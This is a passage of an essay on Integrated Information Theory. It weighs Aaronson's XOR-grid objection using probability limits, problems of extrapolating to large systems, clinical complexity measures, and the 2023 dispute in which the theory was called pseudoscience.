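and since the last term can't be negative, P(T) can't be greater than P(G).

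Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that IIT is true and a 1 percent chance that the grid is conscious. These figures contradict each other because IIT implies that the grid is conscious, just as rain tomorrow afternoon implies rain tomorrow and so can't be the more likely of the two. If she bet at these odds, she would be sure to lose money. She would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if IIT is true, and sell for 1 cent a ticket worth $1 if the grid is conscious, which would leave her 29 cents down. If IIT is true, she then collects a dollar and owes a dollar. If it is false, she collects nothing and may still owe a dollar.

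She can make her opinions consistent by lowering her confidence in IIT to 1 percent, by raising her confidence in a conscious grid to 30 percent, or by moving both to 10 percent. The rule allows any of these changes, since it excludes only her original pair of confidence levels.

There seems to be a mechanical way to choose. Suppose she first treated the two claims as unrelated, then learned that IIT entails a conscious grid. She can list the four possibilities, delete the one in which IIT is true and the grid is not conscious, and scale up the probabilities of the other three so that they total 100 percent.

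| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IIT true, grid conscious | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| IIT true, grid not conscious | 29.7% | 0% |
| IIT false, grid conscious | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| IIT false, grid not conscious | 69.3% | 98.6% |

The probability of IIT falls from 30 percent to 0.4 percent, while that of a conscious grid rises only from 1 percent to 1.4 percent. This apparent support for Aaronson depends on the starting figures. By treating the claims as unrelated, she assumed that the grid would have only a 1 percent chance of being conscious even if IIT were true, which a supporter of IIT would never assume. If her 1 percent applied only to the case where IIT is false, the total probability of a conscious grid would be 30 + 0.7 = 30.7 percent, and she would have nothing to correct.

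So the rule can't settle the argument between Aaronson and Tononi, but it excludes the middle position of finding IIT quite promising and the conscious grid ridiculous. Many researchers may be close to that position. According to Nautilus, nearly half of the respondents to a survey at the field's main conference called IIT "definitely promising" or "probably promising". They could avoid the contradiction if they meant only that part of the theory is likely to survive, because a theory limited to human brains entails nothing about grids.

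### From a few gates to large systems

The limit on confidence applies only to the extent that the theory really has that consequence, which is often uncertain for large systems. Exact calculation is practical only for small networks, so applying the verdicts to brains or large circuits usually means extrapolating.

Albantakis argues that lessons from small networks apply to large ones, as they do with toy models in other sciences. Small modular, grid-like and random networks show which features raise or lower integration. IIT's developers use those features to explain why the cerebellum contributes nothing to our experience, and why consciousness fades in deep sleep and seizures, when causal interactions among cortical neurons break down.

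Some of these extrapolations are much safer than others. Mayeux proved his result for XOR rings of every length he covers, so a ring of a million units requires no guesswork. Findlay and colleagues' claim about larger computers rests on an argument about how engineers design them. The claim about the cerebellum rests on its resemblance to small feed-forward and modular networks. That resemblance could mislead, because large networks that look almost the same can score very differently. Cutting a few connections in Mayeux's ring, for example, reverses the verdict on it. A "mostly" feed-forward network also needn't score zero. Nobody has calculated a version 4.0 score for the cerebellum, Tononi's favourite success, or for a large square grid, Aaronson's favourite counterexample, so both cases rest on extrapolation.

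Klincewicz and colleagues go further and say nobody could calculate a brain's Φ even in principle, because the calculation would have to cover every component at every scale, from quantum events to brain regions and from nanoseconds to days. But having an enormous number of cases to check doesn't by itself make a calculation impossible in principle, and Mayeux's proof shows that a mathematician can sometimes avoid checking them one by one. Barrett and Mediano give a better reason for the same conclusion, arguing that Φ has no definite value for many physical systems.

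A grid's behaviour is much easier to extrapolate than its score. If each gate takes the XOR of its four neighbours, then after two steps its value is the XOR of the starting values two places away in each direction, because every other contribution appears an even number of times and cancels. The same pattern holds after 4 steps, 8 steps and every further doubling. After 1,024 steps, a gate far enough from the edges holds the XOR of the four starting values 1,024 places away in each direction. Aaronson says that he can imagine neuroscientists discovering hidden intelligence in the cerebellum but hardly in a mesh of XOR gates, and this simple pattern supports him for grids of any size. Tononi can still say that a system needs no intelligence to have an experience.

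### From a circuit diagram to a device

A diagram of XOR gates also leaves out most of what a physical grid would contain. Patrick, a reader of Aaronson's post, suggested that a block of diamond might be conscious according to IIT, since a tap sends a vibration through a lattice in which every atom affects its neighbours. He then noticed that in a large enough diamond the vibration would fade into random noise before it reached the far side. Signals in a large XOR grid would fade too unless something kept restoring them. Electronic gates restore them using transistors and a power supply, and an IIT analysis has to include the causal powers of those parts too.

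A simulated grid on a laptop wouldn't count as a grid under IIT either, for the same reason that the 117-unit computer lacks the experience of the system it simulates. The DVD player that Aaronson used to make his argument vivid is a similar case. An ordinary player decodes discs on conventional digital chips, which IIT's developers expect to break up into many tiny systems, so IIT and common sense may agree that ordinary players have no rich consciousness.

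An engineer would therefore have to build the disputed machine specially. This weakens the analogy with ice and boiling water, which everyone has encountered. But the objection remains, because few people who think a DVD player is unconscious would change their minds if an engineer rewired it so that its gates influenced one another directly.

We can include this uncertainty in the limit on confidence. Let D be the claim that a particular device is conscious. If IIT makes D likely without entailing it, the limit becomes

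P(T) ≤ P(D) / P(D given T).

Suppose someone gives the device a 1 percent chance of being conscious and thinks that, if IIT is true, there is an even chance that the device has the structure in the diagram and is conscious. Her confidence in IIT can then be at most 1 percent divided by 0.5, or 2 percent. If she thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that the hardware matches the diagram, the limit rises to 20 percent. Doubts about the hardware can therefore make IIT much harder to refute, but they also make it harder to say what IIT implies about a real object.

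### A universal theory and an index for brains

None of the seven cases shows that doctors should stop using a measure that works on patients. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* (Boly, 2026) reports that the perturbational complexity index, which scores the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, is moving toward clinical use. Researchers set the score that separates conscious from unconscious states by testing people who could communicate, and patients who were awake, asleep or anaesthetised. They then apply that threshold to patients with disorders of consciousness, as Boly shows. Applying it to these patients is also an extrapolation, but only from one human brain to another.

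But the index's success gives little support to IIT as a universal theory. Klincewicz and colleagues point out that nearly any sensible measure of complexity would be higher in waking brains than in brains under anaesthesia. They also note that waking people differ from unconscious ones in many ways besides consciousness, and that much of the activity in a waking brain is unconscious. They say that testing IIT would require a measurement that follows from the theory's mathematics, as a pendulum's speed at each moment follows from the equation for its swing.

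Such evidence should change confidence in IIT only slightly. Suppose someone gives IIT a 30 percent chance of being true, and a study then finds lower complexity under anaesthesia. If that result is certain if IIT is true and 90 percent likely if it is false, their confidence should rise to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 32 percent.

Some authors distinguish "weak" IIT, the search for signs of integration in brains, from "strong" IIT, the claim that every experience is identical to a causal structure. A verdict on a grid bears only on the strong version, but most of the brain data supports only the weak one. Predictions that few other theories share could connect the two. Albantakis mentions the prediction that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as their connections still work, which resembles the claim about the inactive grid. Researchers were testing this prediction in 2025.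 If it failed, IIT's defenders would lose a main reason for thinking that a grid with every gate at 0 has an experience. If it succeeded, that would show that silent neurons matter in a brain but leave open whether silent gates matter outside one.

### The charge of pseudoscience

This gap between the general theory and its tests led to the public letter of September 2023 that called IIT pseudoscience. According to *The CBC theory and its entailments* (Reber, Miller and colleagues, 2023), 124 scholars signed it. They were reacting to publicity about an experiment in which the Cogitate Consortium tested predictions of IIT and of global workspace theory on people. They complained that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT (The New York Times, 2025). The letter, as quoted in Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity*, says that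 IIT should be labelled pseudoscience until the theory as a whole is testable, not just "hand-picked auxiliary components" that other theories share. It also says that the signatories do not think IIT lacks intellectual merit.

In the 2025 sequel, Klincewicz and colleagues use the inactive grid as one of their main examples. They argue that if such a grid is conscious with no observable consequences, calling it conscious is no different from saying it has a soul. The contributors include several critics from earlier disputes, among them Doerig, Herzog, Schurger and Hanson.

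The comparison with souls is only partly fair. Scientists often accept claims they can't check because the claims follow from a theory they have tested elsewhere. For example, physicists use general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole, from which no signal can return. The claim about the grid could gain support in the same way if experiments on people confirmed the rest of IIT. But physicists have tested general relativity's equations to high precision, while nobody has measured Φ in a brain. The claim that the grid is conscious will have very little support of this kind until someone tests a prediction that depends on IIT's distinctive claims.

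Aaronson concludes from the grid that IIT is wrong, though he praises it for being precise enough to be wrong, which he says puts it in roughly the top 2 percent of mathematical theories of consciousness. Klincewicz and colleagues, in their letter, conclude from the same grid that IIT's core claims are untestable. A critic can't fully rely on both arguments, because the grid refutes IIT only if we know that the grid is unconscious, and in that case IIT has made a testable prediction that is false. If we can't know, the grid may still illustrate why the theory is hard to test.

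A reader told Aaronson that we should reject theories only for failed predictions about observable phenomena. Aaronson asked what IIT predicts that we could observe, if a highly conscious DVD player doesn't count as such a failure. If it predicts nothing observable, he asked, shouldn't we reject it as unfalsifiable? IIT's defenders can best answer with the predictions about silent neurons and changed connections, which concern what people would report. Given those predictions, it is too strong to call IIT untestable in principle, although testing them wouldn't show directly whether a grid is conscious.

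In their 2025 reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues reject the label. The New York Times quotes their remark that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". They write that IIT starts from subjective experience and accounts for it in objective, testable terms. They also write that the attack exposes a crisis in computational functionalism, which they regard as the dominant view. The claim of a crisis seems doubtful, because someone who rejects functionalism, for example because they think only living brains are conscious, can still think that IIT lacks evidence. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assess the charge and try to draw constructive lessons from the dispute.

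Klincewicz and colleagues also fear that equating Φ with consciousness, without testing, could influence abortion law, the care of unresponsive patients, and the treatment of insects, lab-grown brain tissue and AI systems. Their call for caution is reasonable, but it applies to other theories as well. A court might protect a grid that feels nothing if it relied on IIT, or fail to protect an animal that feels pain if it relied on a theory that requires speech or reasoning for consciousness.
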